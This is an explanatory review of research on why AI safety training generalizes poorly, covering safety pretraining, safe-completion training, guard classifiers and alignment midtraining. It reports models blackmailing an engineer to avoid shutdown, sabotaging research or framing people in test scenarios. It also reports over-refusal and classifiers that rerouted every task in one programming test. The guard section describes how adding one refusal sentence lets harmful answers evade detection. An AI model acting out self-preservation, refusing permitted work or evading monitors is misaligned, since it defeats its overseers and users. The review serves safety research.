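A model that often gets the answer from a label gets less training in inferring it from a few clues, though with longer prompts it can infer the rules from the sequence itself. If this carries over to web text, training with web addresses could make a model respond more strongly to a site's name and less strongly to a sentence or two in the site's style.

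*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) later found that other labels can speed up training if they are detailed enough. A fine-grained quality score helped, but the same score rounded to three levels did not. At least one released model already uses the general method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each pretraining document.

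### The missing link to safety training

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how metadata conditioning interacts with later training. Their models had no safety training, so the experiments can show what a pretrained model associates with an address, but not whether a model returns to those associations after it has learned to refuse.

The closest later work combines conditioning in pretraining with instruction tuning. Castillo and colleagues built Mancelle-3B, a three-billion-parameter model with a separate input for labels describing the next stretch of text. Each of the 844 labels stood for a feature of the text, and all were available throughout pretraining and instruction tuning. The model uses this input when processing the main text, but the main text cannot alter it. After instruction tuning, the researchers used the labels to make the model express a chosen concept,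 and an automated opponent tried to undo this by adding to the prompt. The model kept 92% of the effect, compared with 26% and 19% for two stronger models that received the same kind of steering as an ordinary instruction.

Conditioning learned in pretraining can survive instruction tuning and persist when the prompt's text conflicts with it. But the main tests measured whether a concept appeared in the answer, not whether the model refused a harmful request. The design also differs from a user naming a website, because the model receives the control labels separately from the user's words.

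*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tests refusals directly, though without source labels. In its experiment, two copies of a model each received a final 500 million tokens of pretraining, one on web text and the other on safety text. After the same instruction tuning, the two copies refused about equally often. During further identical training, the copy that had seen safety text lost far fewer of its refusals. Pretraining text can evidently leave differences that do not appear in a refusal test until after later training.

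Labels that developers add after pretraining can also have an effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on toxic replies from the Reddit forum Change My View, with a prompt that asked for a mean or harassing response. The aim is for the model to associate the toxicity with the instruction, so that it is less likely to be toxic when nobody asks for it. Prompts like this worked better than unrelated ones, such as an instruction to answer in English.

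Source labels could work in the same way, so that a model shows the bad habits it learned from a site only in text that carries the site's address. A user might then bring those habits back by supplying the address. The most important question for the source-habit view is whether safety training would prevent this.

Researchers could test this view by pretraining two models on the same documents, one with web addresses included and one without, and giving both the same safety training. They would then compare how the models respond to the same harmful requests when different sites are named. If refusals fail because of habits learned from each source, the responses of the model trained with addresses should vary more from site to site. Its failures to refuse should also be concentrated on sites whose pretraining pages contain material similar to what is requested.

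### Putting refusals into the pretraining text

Developers can also try to give a model better habits to fall back on. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) began by scoring web pages for harm from 0 to 5. They scored each page with both a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples and a language model, and kept the higher score.

The researchers then used a language model to rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or other forms that kept the facts but explained the risks. For example, a page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person politely refuses and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into educational articles.

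Finally, they inserted a special warning token at random places in harmful text, so that the model would learn to predict it near such text. While the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token.

All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and later received the same instruction tuning, including safety examples, except that the models that used warning tokens had some tagged examples. Right after this tuning, every version complied with almost no harmful requests on standard tests. The differences appeared when the researchers trained the models further on school mathematics, which is harmless but can weaken refusals.

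| Pretraining text | Harmful-compliance rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Educational articles added | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tokens | 8.4% |

These results support part of the source-habit view. Once later training weakened the refusals, the models' behaviour depended heavily on their pretraining data. When the researchers added the warning token only during instruction tuning, the rate after mathematics training was about 30%, so learning the association early seems to matter. Gehman and colleagues similarly found that adding toxicity labels in a short extra round of pretraining did little to make GPT-2 less toxic.

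The experiment doesn't test unfamiliar sources. Its requests came from standard sets, and ordinary safety training was enough to handle them until the mathematics training. The view predicts that a model with intact safety training will also fail when a request falls outside what that training covered. To test this, the researchers would have had to use requests in unfamiliar forms before any further training.

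The effect on harmless requests is a little unclear. Maini and colleagues mention over-refusal as a modest drawback in their introduction, but their test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects showed no such drawback.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) then varied when the rewritten pages and refusals were added. They trained models on only safe text at first and added the new material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, or never. With ordinary text generation, the pretrained models were safest when the material was added after 20% or 60%, and least safe when it was never added. With the search procedure that avoids warning tokens, adding it early worked best. Models that started early also trained on more safety material in total, but more material did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone does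 not explain the results.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) makes a more direct comparison with safety training alone. One model learned to reflect on the safety of text only after pretraining, and another learned to do so both during and after pretraining. The second model detected 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the first. It also raised slightly more false alarms, with 94.9% of its warnings correct, compared with 97.8%. The second model kept the habit of reflecting for longer under deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

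### Whether to remove toxic text

Even if models learn bad habits from bad sources, there is evidence against simply deleting those sources. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to produce toxic language but also worse at recognising it. Maini and colleagues found that a model trained only on the safest pages did worse than one trained on unfiltered web text. They suggest that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it.

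Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for keeping some toxic text in training data in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text and added different amounts of 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, on prompts about minority groups.

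| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but easier to correct. Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. They define a feature's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other feature,

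Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. In a tiny artificial model, a feature's entanglement fell as the training data included more examples of it. If toxicity has a more distinct direction, developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the Olmo model trained with 4chan.

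With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the data came from 4chan, and it rose again at higher shares. Strong steering reduced the toxicity score to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The results also concern abusive language, and refusing a dangerous request is a different skill, since calm instructions for a crime can score as perfectly polite. Li and colleagues ran one test closer to refusals, using 200 harmful requests with automatically generated additions designed to defeat the model's safeguards. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 4chan and 46% on the clean one. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

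The case for removing text from training data is stronger when the danger comes from what a model knows. Castillo and colleagues cite work by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering out text on dual-use subjects, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, made models more resistant to later harmful fine-tuning. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous cannot easily explain it, whatever source it imitates. The case is weaker for abusive language, because a model can assemble it from common words and needs to recognise it to avoid it.

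Rewriting a source is one way to keep its information while changing the habits a model learns from it. In Maini and colleagues' tests, models trained on the safest pages plus rewritten ones did better than models trained on either the original web text or the safest pages alone. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrote 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages and that the results scored as less toxic than conversations Gemini had made up. The rewriting was meant to keep any useful knowledge in the posts.

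For models of one to two billion parameters, the evidence favours rewriting harmful text over deleting all of it. But rewriting removes much of what makes a source recognisable. If every 4chan thread in the pretraining text has been made polite and instructive, the model may be unable to imitate the site convincingly. It may also fail to treat a request for an article that 4chan users would enjoy as a possible request for racist material.

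## The view that safety should rest on checking the output

In the three views so far, the fault lies in how a model responds to unfamiliar requests. A fourth view is that developers should rely less on judging requests and more on checking answers. People can ask for the same thing in endless styles and formats, but an answer does harm only through what it contains. Working instructions for a weapon have to include the materials and the steps, whether the user asked for a Wikipedia article or a sermon.

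*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) supports this view with 41,944 request-answer pairs from seven models. At least 93% of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe, so a filter that blocked all those requests would mostly have blocked safe exchanges. The researchers also trained guard models to detect harmful exchanges and scored them on a scale where 1 means finding every harmful exchange with no false alarms. The best guard scored 0.885 when it saw the answer, while guards that saw only the request scored between 0.05 and 0.51. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a guard cannot tell from the request alone which of the seven models will refuse it.

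Developers can apply this view during training, by rewarding a model for safe answers instead of for refusals, or after training, by having a guard model check the first model's answers.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI took the first approach with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same information about igniting a firework material. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had ordinary refusal training, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one, although the information would have been equally dangerous in either case.

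In the first stage of safe-completion training, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the company's safety policy along with each request. The model responds in one of three ways: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, or a refusal with an explanation and suggested alternatives. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original requests paired with these responses, leaving the policy out of the prompt.

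Reinforcement learning follows. Under refusal training, the reward depended on whether the model correctly refused. The new reward is

r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. An answer can count as helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful in its place. The scores below are invented, for a request that seeks dangerous details.

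| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details missing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, an answer with a safety score of zero gets a total of zero, however helpful it is. If OpenAI added them instead, the complete instructions would score 1.0, almost as much as the flat refusal's 1.1. But as the second row shows, a partly unsafe answer can still score higher than a flat refusal, so the method depends on a grader that scores borderline answers strictly.

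### The matched experiment

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the kind of safety training. Each version wrote four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and a language model graded the answers.

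The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, where the user's intent was unclear. The two versions were about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, although the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a flat refusal 1 and can give a refusal with useful alternatives 3.

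Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 requests. The researchers did not show them OpenAI's policy, so they mostly did not know how it applied to the requests. The reviewers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
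| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures milder. In the matched pair, reviewers rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe with safe-completion training, and they rated half as many clearly unsafe for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. On 620 requests related to biological risks, automated grading put 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers in the two most harmful categories, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking is a more capable model with different training data, so the matched pair is a better measure of the method's effect, which is a large gain in helpfulness and a modest one in safety.

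The gain on dual-use requests suggests that the model depends less on whether a request sounds malicious. This is only indirect evidence about unfamiliar sources, because Yuan and colleagues sorted requests by intent and type of harm, not by style or by any website mentioned in them. The method also checks answers only during training. If no training request was for an article in the style of a fringe forum, the grader never scored one, and the model has to generalize from other requests, just as it does after refusal training.

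### Guard models

A guard model checks requests, answers or both while people use the system. Guards that read only requests have trouble with unfamiliar wording, as Llama Guard 3 did with the persuasive prompts described earlier. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that each model answered between 366 and 568 persuasively framed harmful requests that both Llama Guard 3 and a monitor of the model's internal activity had let through.

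Anthropic trains its guards for Claude on examples that its researchers deliberately varied in form. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining school chemistry and prohibits helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers then translated, paraphrased and otherwise altered these examples while keeping their meaning. They had found that what a model learned from training directly on successful attacks did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

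One guard read the request. Another read the answer as the model wrote it, estimated after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and could stop it partway. In automated tests that included forms of attack missing from the guards' training data, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open multilingual guard with a more detailed constitution. The constitution's subcategories determine which synthetic examples to create and which harmless examples to pair with the harmful ones. When the guard makes a mistake, its developers also use the subcategories to find where to add data. This applies the missing-data view's remedy to the guard instead of the model.

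Anthropic later found that reading the answer alone was not enough, because some harmful answers look harmless without the user's request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two guard classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This weakens the simplest form of the fourth view, because the harm in an answer can depend on the request.

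### Protection, over-refusal and cost

Reading both sides of every conversation with a capable guard is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers Claude has already computed while writing. For each token, it calculates

p(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the model's internal activity, W and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result to a probability. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger guard, and the final score combined the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the guard. The probe and the guard tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more than either did alone.

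The table compares four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious failures found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One guard that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
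| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the gain in protection is less certain. If the first and last designs had the same underlying failure rate, a result at least this favourable to the last one would still occur about 15% of the time. The attempts were also not independent, since one person could make thousands of them.

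Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the original guards, and that refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design probably explains only part of the drop in refusals, because the version of the older design in the table already refused just 0.073% of traffic.

These low rates apply to guards that cover only a few kinds of weapon. Broader guards have interrupted users far more often. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards covered areas such as cybersecurity and sent flagged queries to a less capable model. The company had tuned them conservatively and said they triggered in under 5% of sessions. The rate varied widely between tasks, however, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards rerouted every task in one outside programming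 test.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85%, including many triggered by everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions, after complaints from developers. These classifiers screened requests before Fable 5 received them, so their false alarms partly support checking answers instead.

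Checking answers also has practical limits. *Exstill* (2026), a survey of how the leading companies screen traffic, notes that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select what goes to its slower reasoning-based checker, and sometimes runs that checker separately to avoid delaying the answer. A harmful answer may then reach the user before the check finishes. If a fast classifier misses a harmful answer because its style is unfamiliar, the slower but better checker may never receive it.

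### A shortcut in the guards' own training data

Guards also learn from examples and can learn the wrong rule. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guards. It contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "harmless".

Each label may well be correct, but the set has no examples of an answer that contains both a refusal and harmful material. Developers often collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training. In WildGuardMix, 78% of the answers that are not refusals are harmful. A guard that ignored the content and labelled refusals harmless and everything else harmful would be correct about 89% of the time.

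Feng and colleagues tested whether guards had learned something like this rule by adding one sentence of refusal to each of 282 harmful answers from a related test set, leaving the harmful text unchanged. They tried three such sentences, along with three neutral ones, such as a fact about Paris, for comparison. They counted a detection as lost if the guard had flagged the original answer as harmful and any of the three sentences changed its verdict. The table shows results for six of the nine guards, with the sentence at the start of the answer. All figures are percentages of the 282 answers.

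| Guard | Detected originally | Lost after a refusal sentence | Lost after a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, lost more than half of its detections. GuardReasoner's training set is nearly as imbalanced, with only 114 harmful answers among its 19,750 refusals. The Nemotron guard, which was hardly affected, was trained on Aegis2. That set includes 5,200 added safe answers that explain risks, offer other help or change the subject, so refusal wording was a less reliable sign of a harmless answer.

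This pattern fits the explanation that the training data caused the shortcut but does not prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and other training data, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain one guard on a corrected set. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard usually lost more detections, which is a drawback for systems that rely on small guards to keep costs down.

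The researchers reduced the problem without retraining by switching off a small share of each guard's internal components. Across seven guards, the average loss fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, though GuardReasoner 8B still lost 8.5%. Accuracy on unaltered answers changed little.

Feng and colleagues added the refusals artificially, but models also produce mixed answers on their own, such as the false news articles to which ChatGPT attached disclaimers. Safe-completion training probably makes such answers more common, since it teaches a model to decline the dangerous details and still say something useful. When a model includes too much dangerous detail, a guard with this shortcut is more likely to miss the mistake.

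### When the answer takes on the source's style

Checking the output helps most when only the request is unusual. A harmful question in the past tense can lead to ordinary step-by-step instructions, which are common in a guard's training data. When a request names a website, the answer also changes form. It may be an encyclopaedia article, a forum thread or a product review, and these may be as rare in the guard's training data as they are in the model's safety data. Sharma and colleagues list translation and paraphrase among the ways they varied their examples, but not text sources.

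Guards seem to adapt poorly to material unlike their training data. In the study of 41,944 exchanges, existing guards trained only on requests, or on other definitions of harm, were wrong in at least half of the cases they flagged.

A site's style can also make harmful content look ordinary. Advice to treat an infection with something poisonous would stand out in a list of dangerous instructions, but much less in a cheerful recipe with serving suggestions. The guard could also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless insults that friends trade for fun on a forum. In both cases it has to separate what a text would lead someone to do from how such texts usually sound, and the model had the same difficulty with the request.

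A false news article may contain no sign of harm, because it can have the same structure, tone and vocabulary as an accurate report from the same outlet. Like the models tested in 2023, a guard may lack the facts to identify the story as false, and a small guard may contain less factual knowledge than the model it checks.

Researchers could adapt Feng and colleagues' method to measure the effect of style. They would rewrite each harmful answer in the styles of many sites, keeping every dangerous detail, and do the same with harmless answers on similar subjects. For false news, they would pair a true and a false version of each story in the same outlet's style. A guard that reacts to style would flag both versions or neither.

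## Does safety training on some kinds of text protect on others?

A developer can't write safety examples for every website, so it matters how a model behaves on the ones left out. The four views predict different results when a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests that name 19 websites, then tests it on requests that name a twentieth.

| View | Refusals on the twentieth site | What would improve them |
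|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Nearly as reliable as on the 19, if those are varied enough | More varied sites in the safety data |
| Surface wording | Unreliable if the training answers were stock refusals | Answers that explain the harm |
| Source habits | Unreliable if the site's own pages contain similar material | Different pretraining text |
| Checking the output | As reliable as elsewhere, unless the site's style disguises the harm | Checkers trained on answers in more styles |

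The last row also applies to the safe-completion training of Yuan and colleagues, which scores a model's answers by their content.

Most of the relevant experiments left out something other than a website, such as tool use, an output format or a kind of misconduct.

### Near-copies of a test, and conversations unlike it

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models were acting as agents that read email and used tools, but nearly all of Claude 4's safety training data was ordinary chat. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would fix the problem.

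These tests measure what an agent does when it has an incentive to misbehave. They include no harmful requests, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals.

The researchers considered three causes. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the misconduct, other training might have taught it, or safety training might have left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They think the gap was largely responsible. Better safety data reduced the misconduct, and further reinforcement learning reduced it more, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning were the source. Their explanation combines the missing-data view with the source-habit view.

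Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged results across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train on similar situations, so the researchers had Claude generate thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the harmful action.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misconduct |
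|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good conduct and ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More near-copies with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations giving advice on a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and oppose deception, so that it would include reasons in its answers. They removed the instructions before training. The AI did the right thing in both sets of near-copies, but the second was the only set in which it usually explained why.

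In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, a user responsible for a power grid's security wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The AI explains why more people should be involved in that decision and suggests other ways to respond faster. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies.

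This is strong evidence that good conduct can carry over from chat to tool use. However, although the setting was new to the model, the advice data raised much the same moral question as the test. The process for generating the data began with a summary of the misconduct that worried Anthropic, and many of the users in the data were considering breaking a rule or evading oversight for a good cause.

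Changing the setting also did little by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. This shows that the content of the answers mattered, but not which part, because the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it.

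Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The models differ in other ways too, but something similar could happen with websites. If a developer adds the sites from a test to the safety data, the test score may improve much more than refusals on other sites.

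### The AI's name, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in one scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when it was given a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. They suggest that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction about AI often goes. On this explanation, safety training is less effective because it mostly shaped a character called Claude.

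This is some of the better evidence for the source-habit view, since the model seems to fall back on a genre it learned in pretraining. But the surface-wording view can explain it too. If nearly all the safety examples involved an assistant named Claude, the name could have become a cue for good behaviour.

To test the story explanation, the researchers trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it general chat training. Misconduct fell, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other tests. A larger collection, which added documents about Claude's constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. As with the rewritten pages in *Safety Pretraining*, the text changed the assistant's behavior even though it contained no examples of the assistant at work.

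The 19% is not comparable with the 1% from advice conversations, because it covers only blackmail and has a different starting point. In a smaller Claude model, the versions trained on constitution documents kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Another experiment, like the flight simulator with randomly changed walls, added variety that had nothing to do with the right answer. The researchers took chat exercises in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts (the background instructions a developer gives a model). They left the request unchanged, and the tools were never useful for it. Models trained on a mix that included these exercises improved faster on the agent tests.

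The size of this effect is unclear. *Teaching Claude Why* says in its introduction that the change "substantially reduced" misconduct, but its detailed results describe the improvement as small but significant. The tools and the system prompts also changed together, so either could have caused the improvement.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in the same week, is a more controlled test of reasons. It adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model is trained on many generated documents that discuss its model spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave. Examples of good behaviour fit many different rules, as the stop-sign example did, and the documents are meant to make clear which rule the examples illustrate.

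In a small experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about different specs. The first copy's spec explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. The second's explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second favoured American positions on economic and cultural questions. Because the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference must come from the documents.

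Li and colleagues then tested agents. Their spec explained why a model should accept being replaced and why good ends don't always justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
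| Chat examples with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents and the examples worked better together than either did alone. Adding the documents also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. But with nearly 80,000 reasoning examples, Qwen3 showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents. Li and colleagues say a harder test would be needed to see whether the documents still help at that scale.

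They also compared adding reasons with adding rules, starting from a spec of five bare rules. One longer version explained the reasons for each rule, and another of equal length divided the rules into many detailed ones. Both reduced misconduct, but the reasons were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify something harmful. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with detailed rules.

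Covering more cases with detailed rules helped even without an explanation, which fits the missing-data view. Adding reasons helped further, which supports the idea behind the surface-wording view and Wang and colleagues' proposal to train models to reason before refusing. But the spec, like the advice conversations, dealt with the same subject as the test. A spec about self-preservation might not help models refuse requests to write medical misinformation.

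Other companies have had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, compares three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices, another on the same number about AIs that make bad choices, and the third on neither. All three then had reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and coding. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. On more realistic chat tests, the version trained on documents about bad choices mostly did as well as the one trained on documents about good ones. On agent tests, all three had about the same average score.

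The later training may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's results. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its models never saw examples of how to apply the documents. Li and colleagues had found that documents alone had much less effect. But later training can't explain all of the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues improved conduct with documents followed by mostly general chat data. Kutasov and colleagues' documents also discussed Claude's values at length, while OpenAI's mostly described single decisions by fictional AIs.

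Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* comes closer to a replication. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on single exchanges where a user asks for difficult advice, then tested it on longer conversations and agent tasks, including one where it acts as therapist to a client with delusions. The advice data improved results on all four tests. Adding documents improved results on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts that often damaged the model's general abilities.

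The same work describes one way such tests can mislead. The advice data contained no tool use, and some versions of the model became worse at using tools. A model that fails to use a tool may invent an excuse, which an evaluator can mistake for a refusal. Many examples in the data also showed the model asking for clarification, and this repetition led it to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?" A developer who trains on requests naming many websites would need to check for similar habits.

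### Refusals trained on one set and tested on another

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested refusals directly in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*. In their method, SafeSwitch, small classifiers use the model's internal activity to estimate whether it is about to give a harmful answer. If they predict that it is, the system switches on a "refusal head", an adjustment to the model's last layer that makes a refusal with an explanation more likely.

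Using Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained the refusal head on harmful requests from one of two test sets, SORRY-Bench or TrustLLM, and measured harmful compliance on both.

| Refusal head trained on | Compliance on SORRY-Bench | Compliance on TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal head | 58.1% | 19.2% |
| SORRY-Bench | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| TrustLLM | 29.6% | 9.9% |
| Both | 6.6% | 7.6% |

Refusals carried over in both directions. The head trained on SORRY-Bench did slightly better on TrustLLM than the one trained on TrustLLM itself. Han and colleagues suggest that SORRY-Bench's wider range of harmful requests made it better training data, as the missing-data view would predict.

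The experiment probably makes this transfer look easier than it is. Han and colleagues describe restricting the training data only for the refusal head. If the classifiers that decide when to refuse were trained on both sets, the system had already learned to recognise harm in the set meant to be unfamiliar. They also do not report over-refusal for the heads trained on one set. With the head trained on both sets, SafeSwitch lowered the model's score for answering harmless but alarming requests from 73.5 to 62.5.

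The two test sets differ mainly in the requests they contain. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) instead left out an entire form of answer. Models that accept images can often point to something in a picture by returning the coordinates of a box around it, which a robot or another program can then act on. The researchers made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests about images. Each pair contains the same question, such as where in a room someone could inject drugs unnoticed, worded once to call for a text answer and once to call for a box or point.

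All five models refused less often when the request called for a location than when it called for text. On requests involving direct harm, the average refusal rate was 62.9% for text and 19.4% for locations. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on different mixtures of safety data. The results below are refusal rates, so higher is safer.

| Safety data | Direct harm, text | Direct harm, box | Robot safety, text | Robot safety, box |
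|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.0% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| Text answers only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 63.4% | 3.0% |
| Boxes only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 84.8% | 71.3% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 79.9% | 68.9% |

Training on text answers carried over to a new subject but not to a new form of answer. It raised text refusals on the robot-safety set by almost 18 points, even though none of the training data came from that set. It did not raise refusals for box answers on either subject.

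Training on boxes, by contrast, improved refusals in text. One likely reason is that the model already refused many text requests, so it needed only a small change. Another likely reason for the difference is that the text-only mixture still included ordinary box-drawing tasks, which may have taught the model to draw a box whenever asked. Over-refusal complicates the comparison, because refusals on a separate set of harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 27.3% with text-only safety data and to 55.0% with box-only data.

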